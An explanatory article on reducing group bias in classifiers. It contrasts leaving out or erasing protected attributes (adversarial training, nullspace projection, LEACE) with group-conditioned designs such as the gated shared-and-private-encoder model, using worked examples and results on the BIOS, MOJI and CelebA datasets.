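# Group-Conditioned Models for Bias Mitigation: Using Protected Attributes at Prediction Time Instead of Erasing Them

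## What does it mean for a model to use group membership?

A group-conditioned model is a classifier whose prediction depends explicitly on the group a person belongs to, such as women, people over 65 or speakers of a dialect. The group may be an extra input, or it may determine which parts of the model process the person's data. Most methods for reducing bias in classifiers instead withhold the group or try to remove every trace of it from the data. Both approaches address the problem that a classifier trained on everybody's data often makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

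For example, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict a person's job from a short web biography. The biographies state the job in their first sentence, so the researchers removed that sentence. Their simplest classifier used only which words occur in the text. It recognised 71% of the male surgeons in the test data as surgeons, but only 54.5% of the female surgeons. A recruiter who used such a tool to search for surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

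### Measuring the difference between groups

Gender is the protected attribute in this example: a personal characteristic, like race or age, on which law or policy restricts discrimination. Its values define the groups. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data, so for every 10,000 surgeons the counts come out roughly like this:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 1,460 | 8,540 | 10,000 |
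| Classified as surgeons | 796 | 6,063 | 6,859 |
| Classified as something else | 664 | 2,477 | 3,141 |

The true positive rate is the share of the true members of a class that the model recognises. For women it is 796 / 1,460 = 54.5%, and for men 6,063 / 8,540 = 71.0%. The true positive rate gap (from here on, the "gap") is the difference between the two, in this case 16.5 percentage points to the disadvantage of women. In symbols, for a group g and a class y:

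TPR(g, y) = P(prediction = y | group = g, true class = y)

Gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

A classifier that predicts 28 occupations has 28 gaps. Researchers usually combine them into a root mean square by squaring each gap, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Squaring keeps a gap against women in one occupation from cancelling a gap against men in another, and it gives large gaps more weight. For example, two occupations with gaps of 5 points each have a root mean square of 5, while two with gaps of 0 and 10 have a root mean square of 7.1.

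The classifier's errors do more damage than the bottom row of the table shows, because they also change who is left in the pool. Women are 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those the classifier recognised (796 of 6,859). The ratio of women to men is multiplied by the ratio of their true positive rates, 54.5 / 71, or about 0.77. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the minority group's share shrinks whenever that group also has the lower true positive rate, which it nearly always did in their data. Across the 28 occupations, the gap between women's and men's true positive rates had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of women in the job. In occupations dominated by women, men had the lower rate. In a simulation where each round's recognised candidates formed the next round's pool, the imbalance kept growing.

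A gap of zero meets the fairness criterion that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in every group. In lending, the paper's example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, so that people who would default also have the same chance of getting a loan across groups.

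Demographic parity instead requires that every group receive positive decisions at the same rate, regardless of the true labels. Suppose the 10,000 surgeons above come from a pool of 100,000 women and 100,000 men. A flawless classifier would label 1.46% of the women and 8.54% of the men as surgeons. It would satisfy equal opportunity but fail demographic parity, which it could meet only by mislabeling someone. Hardt and colleagues raise this objection and repeat an older one from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), that a lender could meet the requirement by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from another, as long as the acceptance rates match.

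Demographic parity does have a practical advantage, since checking it doesn't require the true labels. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose among several classifiers while cases are still arriving. In that setting, a demographic parity estimate can be updated as soon as a prediction is made, but an equal opportunity estimate can be updated only once the outcome is known. Equal opportunity also assumes that the labels are correct, which is fairly harmless when the label is the job a person states in a biography, but much less so when it records whom a company chose to promote.

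### Three options for the designer

In modern text and image classifiers, an encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, called the representation, and a final classifier turns the representation into a label. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) writes the prediction for an input x as c(h(x)), where h is the encoder and c is the classifier. A protected attribute has "leaked" if a second classifier, trained on the representation alone, can predict the attribute better than chance. A designer who worries about the surgeons has three choices.

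The easiest approach is to leave the attribute out. The designer drops the gender column from a table, or deletes names and pronouns from a text, and trains as usual. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. Neither training nor prediction requires the attribute, but evaluators still need it for a test sample to compute the gap between groups.

With erasure, the designer goes further and trains or edits the representation until the attribute can no longer be predicted from it, for example by training the encoder against a second model trained to recover the attribute. Erasure requires group labels for the training examples, to identify what to remove, but not at prediction time.

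The third choice is to condition on the attribute, which requires the group label in training and again for every person the model classifies. In a very simple version, Hardt and colleagues leave an existing score unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group so that the true positive rates are equal. Conditioning can also be built into the network itself. The gated model in *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) has one shared encoder plus one encoder per group. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a model that needs a group label is harder to use where nobody has collected one.

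Leaving the attribute out and erasing it both produce a group-blind model, meaning one that does not receive the attribute when it predicts. A group-blind model can still be trained with group labels. For example, a designer can use the labels to reweight the training data and then discard them. The difference between using group labels in training and using them in prediction matters when people argue about whether a model uses race or sex.

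### Why leaving the attribute out is not enough

Other features usually reveal a protected attribute even after it is removed. Dwork and colleagues included discrimination through "redundant encodings" in their catalogue of unfair practices, and the term is still used for cases where the attribute's own column is missing but other columns contain partial information about it. A postcode can indicate race, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds first names in a résumé and a person's browsing history as clues to gender. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* that photographs have the same problem even when faces are blurred, because ties and dresses remain visible. In some languages, grammar is also a clue. German nouns for occupations often have a gendered ending, so *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026),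 a study of German résumés written by language models, neutralises those word forms and deletes names and contact details before testing what a classifier can still infer.

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and eleven words such as "she", "his" and "mrs" from the biographies, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. Because occupation alone strongly predicted gender, they drew equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so guessing would have been right half the time. The word-list classifier was right 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%. Among the words the network relied on most were "women", "husband" and "mother". Deleting those too would not have removed all the information about gender, because many other words were weakly correlated with it.

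Deleting the pronouns made the gaps smaller for surgeons and other occupations while overall accuracy stayed about the same, which favours this simple approach. But some gaps remained very large, and their correlation with the share of women in the job only fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-list classifier. The neural network that predicted occupations also put more weight on the word "women" once the pronouns were gone, which suggests that it was using the word as a substitute for them.

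This can happen even when the task is unrelated to gender or race. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network to tell positive from negative tweets, on data where the two racial groups in their labels were equally common in both classes, so race was of no use for the task. A second classifier could still recover race from the representation 64.5% of the time, against 50% by chance. With DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained to predict emojis on 1.2 billion tweets, the figure was 84.7%. The race results are an extreme case, because the race labels were partly inferred from the words of the tweets. But age and gender, which human annotators had labeled, could also be recovered about 67% of the time.

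One response is to delete the proxies as well, but many proxies are also evidence the model can use for its task. A system that recognises what people are doing in a photograph cannot work if the people are blurred out. The word "women" in a doctor's biography may reveal the doctor's gender, but it may also describe the patients and so help identify the doctor's specialty.

If biographies within an occupation carried no information about gender, the true positive rates for women and men would be equal. But a model can contain gender information, and even use it, without producing a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed this in their network, which gave some weight to the word "women" in occupations where the gap was small or absent. Erasure tries to close the gap by removing gender information, while conditioning keeps that information, or adds to it, and tries to close the gap by using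 it better.

### Two datasets: BIOS and MOJI

Han and colleagues compared these strategies on two widely used collections of English text. One is BIOS, the set of biographies behind the surgeon example. Its creators searched web crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines in which a name is followed by "is a" and a job title. They found 397,340 biographies in 28 professions, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers, with a median length of 72 words and punctuation marks. The texts can't be downloaded directly, so later teams have had to scrape them again, and pages disappear. The version that Han and colleagues used has about 396,000 biographies. BIOS treats gender as binary and infers it from pronouns. The creators consider it probably self-identified, because people often write such biographies about themselves in the third person, but they cannot be sure who wrote each text.

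The pattern that 2019 classifiers showed on BIOS also appears in newer language models. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) inserted 470 first names into the same biographies and asked four open language models for the person's occupation. Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors less often, and dietitians more often, when the name was feminine. All four models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the largest models may behave differently.

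MOJI contains tweets labeled by sentiment (happy or sad) and dialect (African American English or Standard American English). The sentiment labels come from emojis that the researchers then removed from the tweets. The dataset has 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 each for development and testing. The training set is balanced by sentiment and by dialect, but its makers deliberately correlated the two. The gap on MOJI averages over both sentiment classes, so a gap of zero would mean equalized odds as well as equal opportunity.

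Papers commonly call the dialect label "race", but it is a weak marker of race. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced the label in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* without asking anyone about their race. They took 59.2 million tweets with location data, looked up the racial make-up of the census area each was sent from (typically 600 to 3,000 residents), and fitted a statistical model that links those percentages to the words people used. The label seems to be a reliable marker of dialect, since 30 of 31 spellings that linguists associate with African American English were at least as common in the language the model assigned to African American areas as elsewhere. However, Blodgett and colleagues stress that not all African Americans speak the dialect and that some of its speakers are not African American.

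Han and colleagues say in their ethics statement that they use only attributes that users have identified themselves. This is not true of MOJI, where the group label is inferred from language use and location, and partly from the same words the classifier reads. A gap on MOJI therefore measures how differently a classifier treats tweets in two styles of English. The dataset can't be used to determine how the classifier treats Black and white users.

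## How does a model with shared and group-specific encoders work?

The gated model has one shared encoder and one encoder for each group, so it has three encoders if the groups are women and men. A person's group label determines which group encoder is active, and a single classifier combines that encoder's output with the shared encoder's. The shared encoder is meant to learn patterns that hold for everybody, while each group encoder is meant to learn patterns particular to its group. Han and colleagues published the design in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

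For an input x, the model computes:

h_s = E(x)

h_g = g_1 E_1(x) + g_2 E_2(x) + … + g_|G| E_|G|(x)

prediction = C(h_s, h_g)

E is the shared encoder, E_j is the encoder for group j, and C is the classifier. The group label g is "one-hot", a list with a 1 for the person's own group and a 0 for every other group. Multiplying by zero removes the other groups' encoder outputs from the sum, so h_g is the output of the person's own group encoder. The model then concatenates h_s and h_g (joins them end to end) and passes the result to C.

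The input x is a list of numbers computed by a pretrained model. For MOJI, it is the 2,304 numbers that DeepMoji computes from a tweet. For BIOS, it is the average of the 768-number lists that the language model BERT computes for the pieces of a biography. Han and colleagues don't train DeepMoji or BERT any further. Each encoder in the gated model is a small network that takes x as input and has two hidden layers of 300 units. All groups in a dataset therefore depend on the same pretrained model, and a group encoder can't recover information missing from that model's output.

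### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose a classifier must separate surgeons from other doctors, using two features of a biography: x1, the number of surgical terms, and x2, the number of times the word "women" occurs. In this invented example, men who write "women" are mostly obstetricians describing their patients. Women who write it mostly belong to an association of women doctors, which is no evidence about their specialty. To keep the arithmetic short, each encoder outputs a single number:

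- Shared encoder: E(x) = x1 − x2
- Women's encoder: E_W(x) = x2
- Men's encoder: E_M(x) = −x2
- Classifier: score = h_s + h_g − 1, and the probability of "surgeon" is 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A biography that contains two surgical terms and the word "women" once has x = (2, 1). The table shows the calculation for a woman and for a man with the same text.

| Step | Woman, g = (1, 0) | Man, g = (0, 1) |
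|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder, h_s | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Group encoder, h_g | 1 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 1 | 0 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| Classifier's input | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Score | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| Probability of "surgeon" | 73% | 27% |

Switching the group label reverses the decision because x2 has a total weight of 0 for women (−1 + 1) and −2 for men (−1 − 1), while x1 has a weight of 1 for both. If the biography didn't contain the word "women", both group encoders would output 0 and the probability would be 73% for either person. The learned difference in weights helps if the word really means different things in the two groups, but the arithmetic would be the same if the difference were an accident of the training data.

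### What each training example changes

Han and colleagues train the gated model with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the true class a low probability. After each batch of examples, gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each example's contribution to the adjustment of group encoder j is multiplied by g_j, which is zero for examples outside group j. Each example therefore updates only the shared encoder, the classifier and its own group's encoder.

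Suppose the woman in the example is a surgeon. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.73, so the error is 0.27. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the shared encoder's weights on (x1, x2) from (1, −1) to about (1.05, −0.97) and the women's encoder's weights from (0, 1) to about (0.05, 1.03). The classifier's weights also change slightly. The men's encoder stays at (0, −1). The woman's predicted probability of being a surgeon rises from 73% to 80%. For a man with the same biography, it rises from 27% to 30%, because his prediction also uses the shared encoder and the classifier.

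On MOJI, the shared encoder learns from all 100,000 training tweets, and each group encoder learns from the 50,000 in its own dialect. This puts smaller groups at a disadvantage, because the encoder for a group that supplies 2% of the data learns from only that 2% but has as many weights as the others. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) raises the same objection to an earlier model, whose private encoders would each need a large dataset. Combining several attributes makes the problem worse. Han and colleagues suggest treating every combination as a group, which gives 2^k groups for k binary attributes. Three attributes would require eight group encoders plus the shared one, and some of the groups would probably be very small.

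The loss does not force the shared encoder to contain only what the groups have in common. In the example, adding x2 to the shared encoder and subtracting it from both group encoders would change the shared encoder to x1, the women's encoder to 0 and the men's encoder to −2·x2, but leave every prediction the same. Because the women's encoder would contribute nothing, the "shared" encoder would be the women's model. Han and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model with only |G| encoders could achieve a similar effect by merging one group with the shared encoder. The shared encoder's weights therefore don't reliably describe what is true of everybody.

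### Size and cost

The MOJI version has 782,402 parameters without gating, when it has one encoder, and 2,346,002 with gating, when it has three. Each encoder has 781,800 parameters, with 2,304 × 300 weights and 300 intercepts in its first layer and 300 × 300 weights and 300 intercepts in its second. The remaining 602 parameters belong to a single classifier with 300 inputs and two output classes.

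This total doesn't quite match the description in the paper. If the model concatenated two lists of 300 numbers, the classifier would need 1,202 parameters, and the total would be 2,346,602. The published number fits a model that adds the two lists. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2022), by the same researchers, uses a sum in a similar layer, where the class label selects the private part instead of the group. With a sum, the classifier must give the same weight to numbers in the same position in the two lists, whereas concatenation allows different weights. The difference is probably minor, because the encoders can adapt to the classifier during training. In the worked example both weights are 1, so the two versions give identical results.

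Tripling the number of parameters hardly changed training or prediction times. The ungated network took 35 seconds to train on MOJI and 16 minutes on BIOS, and the gated one took about as long. To check whether size alone could explain their results, Han and colleagues also trained an ungated network with 2,887,202 parameters on MOJI. Its accuracy and gap were almost the same as those of the smaller ungated network. The code is available in *fairlib* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2022), an open-source toolkit that also includes 13 other methods for reducing bias.

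### Origins in domain adaptation

The division into shared and private parts comes from domain adaptation, which studies how to train a model for several kinds of data, or "domains", such as newspaper articles and product reviews. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2009; first published in 2007) makes this division by copying features, without changing the learning algorithm. An article with features x becomes (x, x, 0), and a review becomes (x, 0, x). The first copy is shared by all domains, and each of the others belongs to one domain. With K domains there are K + 1 copies, just as the gated model has 1 + |G| encoders.

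Daumé's example is a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. "The" is a determiner everywhere, so the program can put that weight in the general block. "Monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware, so its weights belong in the domain blocks. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) rewrites the method so that the weights for each domain are the sum of a general part and a part for that domain. In the worked example, the weights for women are likewise the sum (1, −1) + (0, 1) = (1, 0).

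The copies alone leave the same ambiguity as in the gated model, because weight can move between the blocks without changing any prediction. Daumé shows that the usual penalty on large weights resolves it. The penalty is smallest when the domains' total weights are close to each other, so they differ only where that improves the fit to the data. Daumé's method had the lowest error, or tied for it, on every task except where the domains were eight sections of the Brown corpus, a single collection of English texts. Daumé attributes this exception to the sections being too similar to the other data for separate weights to be useful.

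Later versions used neural networks. *Frustratingly Easy Neural Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Stratos and Sarikaya, 2016) replaced the K + 1 copies of the features with K + 1 LSTMs, networks that process text word by word. One LSTM learned patterns common to all 17 domains, and each of the others learned the patterns of a single domain.

Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016), in *Domain Separation Networks*, used shared and private encoders for images, but for nearly the opposite purpose. They wanted to classify images from one domain using labels only from another, such as plain handwritten digits. A decoder reconstructs each image from the shared and private representations together, while a penalty keeps the two from overlapping. The classifier uses only the shared representation. The private encoders are meant to absorb details such as the background and so keep them out of the shared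 representation. If the domains were demographic groups, this would be a form of erasure, because it keeps group-specific information from the classifier. Han and colleagues cite the paper as an inspiration, but their classifier uses both representations.

The gated model's closest predecessor is a text classifier by two of the same researchers. In *What's in a Domain?*, Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018) gave each domain a private encoder, added a shared one, and fed their concatenated outputs to a single classifier. They also trained the shared encoder against an adversary, a second model trained to predict the domain from that encoder's output. The gated model has no such adversary. In a test on identifying the language of texts from seven new sources, a pooled model averaged 92.7% accuracy, the model with shared and private encoders 93.7%, and the version with the adversary 94.9%. Keeping domain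 information out of the shared encoder thus helped at least as much as adding private encoders.

Li and colleagues point out that separate models can't learn from each other's data, while a single model that ignores the domain loses useful information, such as the domain's vocabulary and its "class skew", meaning that some labels are more common there than elsewhere. Using class skew is a legitimate way to improve accuracy in domain adaptation, but when the domains are groups of people, it could make a hiring model less likely to label someone a surgeon because she is a woman.

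### Other ways for the group to enter the network

A designer can use the group label at other points in a network, and the point chosen determines what can differ between groups. The table compares six designs for a task with two groups. The parameter counts use the layer sizes of the MOJI network. The gated model's count is published, and the others are calculated the same way.

| Design | What can differ between groups | Main limitation | Parameters |
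|---|---|---|---|
| Group as an extra input | The intercept; with hidden layers, potentially anything | The network may not learn the difference | 782,702 |
| Separate output layers | How much each learned feature counts | All groups have the same learned features | 783,004 |
| Group-specific normalisation | The strength and baseline of each hidden unit | Each unit combines the same inputs for everyone | 784,802 |
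| Gated model | The learned features | Each group encoder needs enough data | 2,346,002 |
| Experts chosen by a router | The mix of experts | A group may not get an expert of its own | 1,569,414 |
| Fully separate models | Everything | Groups can't learn from each other's data | 1,564,804 |

The simplest design adds the group label to the input. In a linear model, this only shifts the intercept, as *Learning Domain-Invariant Subspace using Domain Features and Independence Maximization* (2016) shows for domains. In the surgeon example, the label could raise or lower every woman's score by the same amount, but it couldn't make the word "women" affect men's scores but not women's. The separate cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues have the same limitation.

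A network with hidden layers doesn't have this limitation in principle. A hidden unit can compute x2 − 10 for women and x2 for men, then replace negative values with zero. Its output is 0 for any woman whose biography contains "women" fewer than ten times. Subtracting twice this output from x1 − 1 reproduces the worked example exactly. But the network may not learn such a unit during training. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) studied how different people rate the same text, for example for politeness. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with a description of the rater added to the text. The model had difficulty capturing differences between groups, even on datasets where ratings depended strongly on demographics.

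With separate output layers, all groups use the same encoder, but each has its own final classifier. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the prediction for group a as h_a(f(x)), where f is the encoder and h_a is the group's classifier. This adds only 602 parameters on MOJI and lets the model weigh the same features differently for each group. It works for the surgeon example if the encoder outputs x1 and x2 separately. If the encoder outputs only x1 − x2, no output layer can recover x1, which the women's classifier needs.

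Many deep networks have normalisation layers, which subtract the average from each unit's output, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by a learned scale and add a learned shift. In a group-specific version, each group has its own averages, scales and shifts. A feature can then count twice as much for one group, or not at all for another. The model can make these adjustments in every layer, whereas separate output layers act only at the end. Each unit still combines the same inputs for everybody, so a feature that only one group needs takes up units in the shared network that other features could use.

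Fully separate models are the most flexible, but each learns only from its own group's data. Tan and colleagues note that separate models can do worse than a pooled model when the groups are similar, because the pooled model has more data on the patterns they share. On MOJI, two separate models would have fewer parameters than the gated model, and a large enough separate model could represent anything the gated model computes for its group. The gated model's advantage is that it lets each group benefit from the other groups' examples.

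### How the gated model differs from a mixture of experts

The gated model resembles a mixture of experts, a design now common in large language models. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, define it as

f(x) = α_1(x) f_1(x) + α_2(x) f_2(x) + … + α_K(x) f_K(x)

Each f_i is an expert, and the weights α_i add up to 1. A gating network, or router, computes the weights from the input and is trained together with the experts.

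Han and colleagues list three differences between the gated model and a mixture of experts in an appendix. The router in a mixture of experts learns which expert to use, while the gated model uses the group label. The gated model's shared encoder contributes to every prediction, whereas the experts work independently. Finally, each expert has its own output layer, but the gated model passes the shared and group-specific representations to one classifier.

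With a fixed label, we know which weights each group uses and whose data trained them. A router can send similar groups to the same expert, which may help small groups, but it can also learn to ignore the group. The other two differences depend on the design. For example, the experts in Xu and colleagues' model share a single output layer.

Their model has as many experts as demographic groups, but it doesn't assign one to each. The router takes the text and learned representations of the individual rater and the rater's demographics, then selects the two or three experts with the highest scores. Extra terms in the loss keep the experts different from each other and keep the router from relying on only a few. After training, the experts used varied by group. The variation was largest for race on the politeness dataset, where race was also the strongest predictor of people's ratings. On a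 safety dataset, where demographics hardly mattered, the fine-tuned Llama model was more accurate. The groups here are those of the people who judge a text, so the model predicts differences of opinion and was not built to close a gap in true positive rates.

### Adapters in large pretrained models

Giving each group its own copy of a model with billions of parameters would take a lot of memory and computation. Recent designs instead use adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a pretrained model. The most common type is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller matrices, U and V, so the layer uses W + UV. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the rank (the number of columns in U and rows in V) is 8, U and V contain 16,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in W.

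*FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes part of the adapter group-specific. Its FairLoRA method, for medical images, adds U S_g V to the weights of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. All groups share U and V, which determine the directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output. Each group has its own S_g, which sets the strength of each direction. At rank 8, another group would require only 8 more numbers per matrix. A group can strengthen or weaken the shared directions but can't add its own, a limitation similar to that of group-specific normalisation.

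Other adapters are conditional, but not group-conditioned in the way the gated model is. In *FairNet* (2025), each protected attribute has its own adapter and a detector that switches it on. Training the adapter makes representations more alike for people who have the same true label but belong to different groups. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) describes a system for recommending products or films that gives a language model one adapter per attribute and multiplies each adapter's effect by a learned number between 0 and 1. The system also uses fixed projections to remove information about the attributes, so it combines erasure with adapters that can add something back.

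An adapter that has learned about a protected attribute can also be used solely to erase information about it. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (2025) tests a method that first trains an adapter to predict the attribute, then subtracts a scaled version of the adapter from the pretrained weights. The subtraction is meant to make the model worse at recognising the attribute before it learns its actual task.

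## What is lost when group information is erased?

Erasing group information usually makes error rates more equal between groups, but it can remove information that the classifier needs for its task. This loss tends to be greater when group and label are closely correlated. Erasure is rarely complete, because a more powerful model can often recover the attribute from what remains.

### Adversarial training

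Adversarial erasure trains the encoder against a second model, the discriminator. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han and colleagues write the training objective as:

min (encoder, classifier) max (discriminator) L(y, ŷ) − λ L(g, ĝ)

L(y, ŷ) is the classifier's cross-entropy loss on the label, L(g, ĝ) is the discriminator's loss on the group, and λ sets the weight of erasure. The discriminator maximises the expression by learning to predict the group, which lowers L(g, ĝ). The encoder and classifier minimise it, so the encoder learns a representation that keeps information about the label but not the group.

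Suppose λ = 1, the classifier's loss is 0.5 and the discriminator's loss is 0.3, so the objective equals 0.2. If the encoder changes so that the discriminator can only guess between two equally common groups, the discriminator's loss rises to 0.69. The change improves the objective as long as the classifier's loss rises by less than 0.39. Training can therefore reduce accuracy on the task to hide the group, and a larger λ allows a larger reduction.

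After training, the designer discards the discriminator, so the finished model has the same parts as an ordinary classifier.

The standard discriminator doesn't receive the true label, so the encoder has to hide every difference between the groups, including those that exist only because some labels are more common in one group. This pushes the model towards demographic parity. Han and colleagues' version also gives the discriminator the true label, so the encoder has to hide only the differences between groups among people with the same label, which corresponds to equal opportunity.

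The comparison of the two versions on MOJI used the fairest models within a 5% limit on lost accuracy. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 72.3% and a gap of 38.8 points. Standard adversarial training reduced the gap to 7.1 points with an average accuracy of 68.1%, but accuracy varied widely over five runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The label-aware version reduced the gap to 4.8 points with an accuracy of 70.3%, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On BIOS, with four groups defined by gender and economic status, both versions helped much less.

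A discriminator's failure to predict an attribute during training is weak evidence that the attribute is gone from the representation. Elazar and Goldberg found that a new classifier with the same architecture could often still extract it.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, avoid the contest between two networks. They take an encoder that has already finished training and edit its output in three steps:

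1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group. Its weights define a direction w in the space of representations.
2. Remove each representation's component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the result and repeat, until no linear classifier predicts the group better than always guessing the larger one.

If w has length 1, the second step replaces x with x − (w·x)w. For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), w·x is 2, so the new representation is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Its product with w is zero, as is everyone else's, so the first classifier can no longer distinguish the groups. The method is called iterative nullspace projection because the vectors whose product with w is zero form the "nullspace" of w.

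One round is often not enough, because other directions may also carry information about the group. For BERT representations of biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers one after another, which removed up to 300 of the 768 dimensions. They trained each classifier only on people from one randomly chosen profession, to target differences within a class, as the label-aware discriminator does. After the last round, they retrained the occupation classifier on the edited representations.

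In tests on tweets, erasure reduced accuracy more when dialect was correlated with sentiment. When each dialect made up half of each sentiment class, erasure reduced accuracy from 76% to 75% and the gap between dialects from 19 to 16 points. When 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad tweets were in African American English, it reduced accuracy from 84% to 67% and the gap from 45 to 15 points.

Some of that lost accuracy was probably never useful. The 84% accuracy suggests that the test tweets had the same skew, so the classifier could score higher by guessing sentiment from dialect. If erasure had removed only this shortcut, accuracy should have stayed near the 75% reached with balanced data. The further drop to 67% suggests that erasure also removed information about sentiment.

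### Erasing a single direction

Later work showed that hundreds of projections are unnecessary if the aim is only to stop linear classifiers from detecting the group. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection based on the groups' means hid gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed the relationships between other words less.

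*LEACE* (2023) proves that some linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have different average representations. The averages of two groups differ along only one direction, so removing that direction is enough. The paper's method, least-squares concept erasure, rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the direction, and then undoes the rescaling. This makes the group averages equal with the smallest possible average change to the representations.

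After this edit, every linear score has the same average in both groups. This is a form of demographic parity, but it doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. For example, scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 in one group and 2, 2, 2 and 2 in the other both average 2. A cut-off of 1.5 would select one person from the first group and everyone from the second.

The table shows how both methods changed occupation classifiers on BIOS. The gaps are root mean squares over the 28 occupations.

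| Representation and method | Accuracy before → after | Gap before → after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, iterative projection | 78.2% → 80.1% | 20.3 → 12.4 |
| FastText word vectors, iterative projection | 78.1% → 73.0% | 18.4 → 8.9 |
| BERT, iterative projection | 80.9% → 75.2% | 18.4 → 9.5 |
| BERT, LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 19.8 → 8.4 |
| BERT, LEACE, classifier refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 19.8 → 15.8 |

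Erasure narrowed the gap in every case, and with word counts it also improved accuracy. But about two thirds of LEACE's improvement disappeared when the researchers refitted the occupation classifier to the edited representations. This is likely because women and men can have equal averages across the whole dataset and still differ within a profession, and a new classifier can use those differences. The iterative method reduced accuracy more, but it kept its smaller gap after retraining, perhaps because it removed many more directions and looked for them within professions.

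### Can a later model recover the attribute?

Both projection methods protect only against linear classifiers. In an experiment on word vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at recovering gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this weakness by using the gradients of a neural network, instead of the weights of a linear classifier, to decide what to remove.

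He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found the same weakness in current image encoders. They used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes such as "smiling" and "young". For each of 85 pairs of attributes, they used one as the task and tried to hide the other. They measured recovery with AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random person who has the attribute higher than a random person who doesn't, which is 0.5 by chance.

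After LEACE, a linear model predicting the protected attribute scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the theorem requires, and between 0.54 and 0.55 on new photographs. A small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90. An auditor who tested only a linear model could therefore conclude that the attribute had been erased when most of it was still recoverable.

### Erasing the group or hiding it within each class

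He and colleagues also prove that the usual goal of erasure conflicts with hiding the attribute among people with the same label. If group and label are correlated, a linear eraser can't achieve both and still leave the label linearly predictable.

Suppose 60% of the men and 20% of the women in a pool of doctors are surgeons. A score that averages 1 for surgeons and 0 for other doctors, whatever their gender, averages 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. Ordinary erasure removes this difference, although it only reflects who is a surgeon. Keeping surgeons one point above other doctors then requires raising every woman's score by 0.4 relative to the men's, so female surgeons average 1.4 and male surgeons 1.0. If scores vary similarly in both groups, a single cut-off would correctly identify a larger share of the female surgeons than of the male surgeons, a gap created by erasure.

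The score could instead separate surgeons from other doctors less well among men. Either way, it treats surgeons or other doctors differently by gender, unless it stops separating surgeons from other doctors at all.

He and colleagues observed this overcorrection in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which treats that condition. A collapsed lung was visible in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear detector from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated cases became harder to detect than untreated ones. The AUROC of a neural network fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the lung was still present in a form that the linear detector couldn't use.

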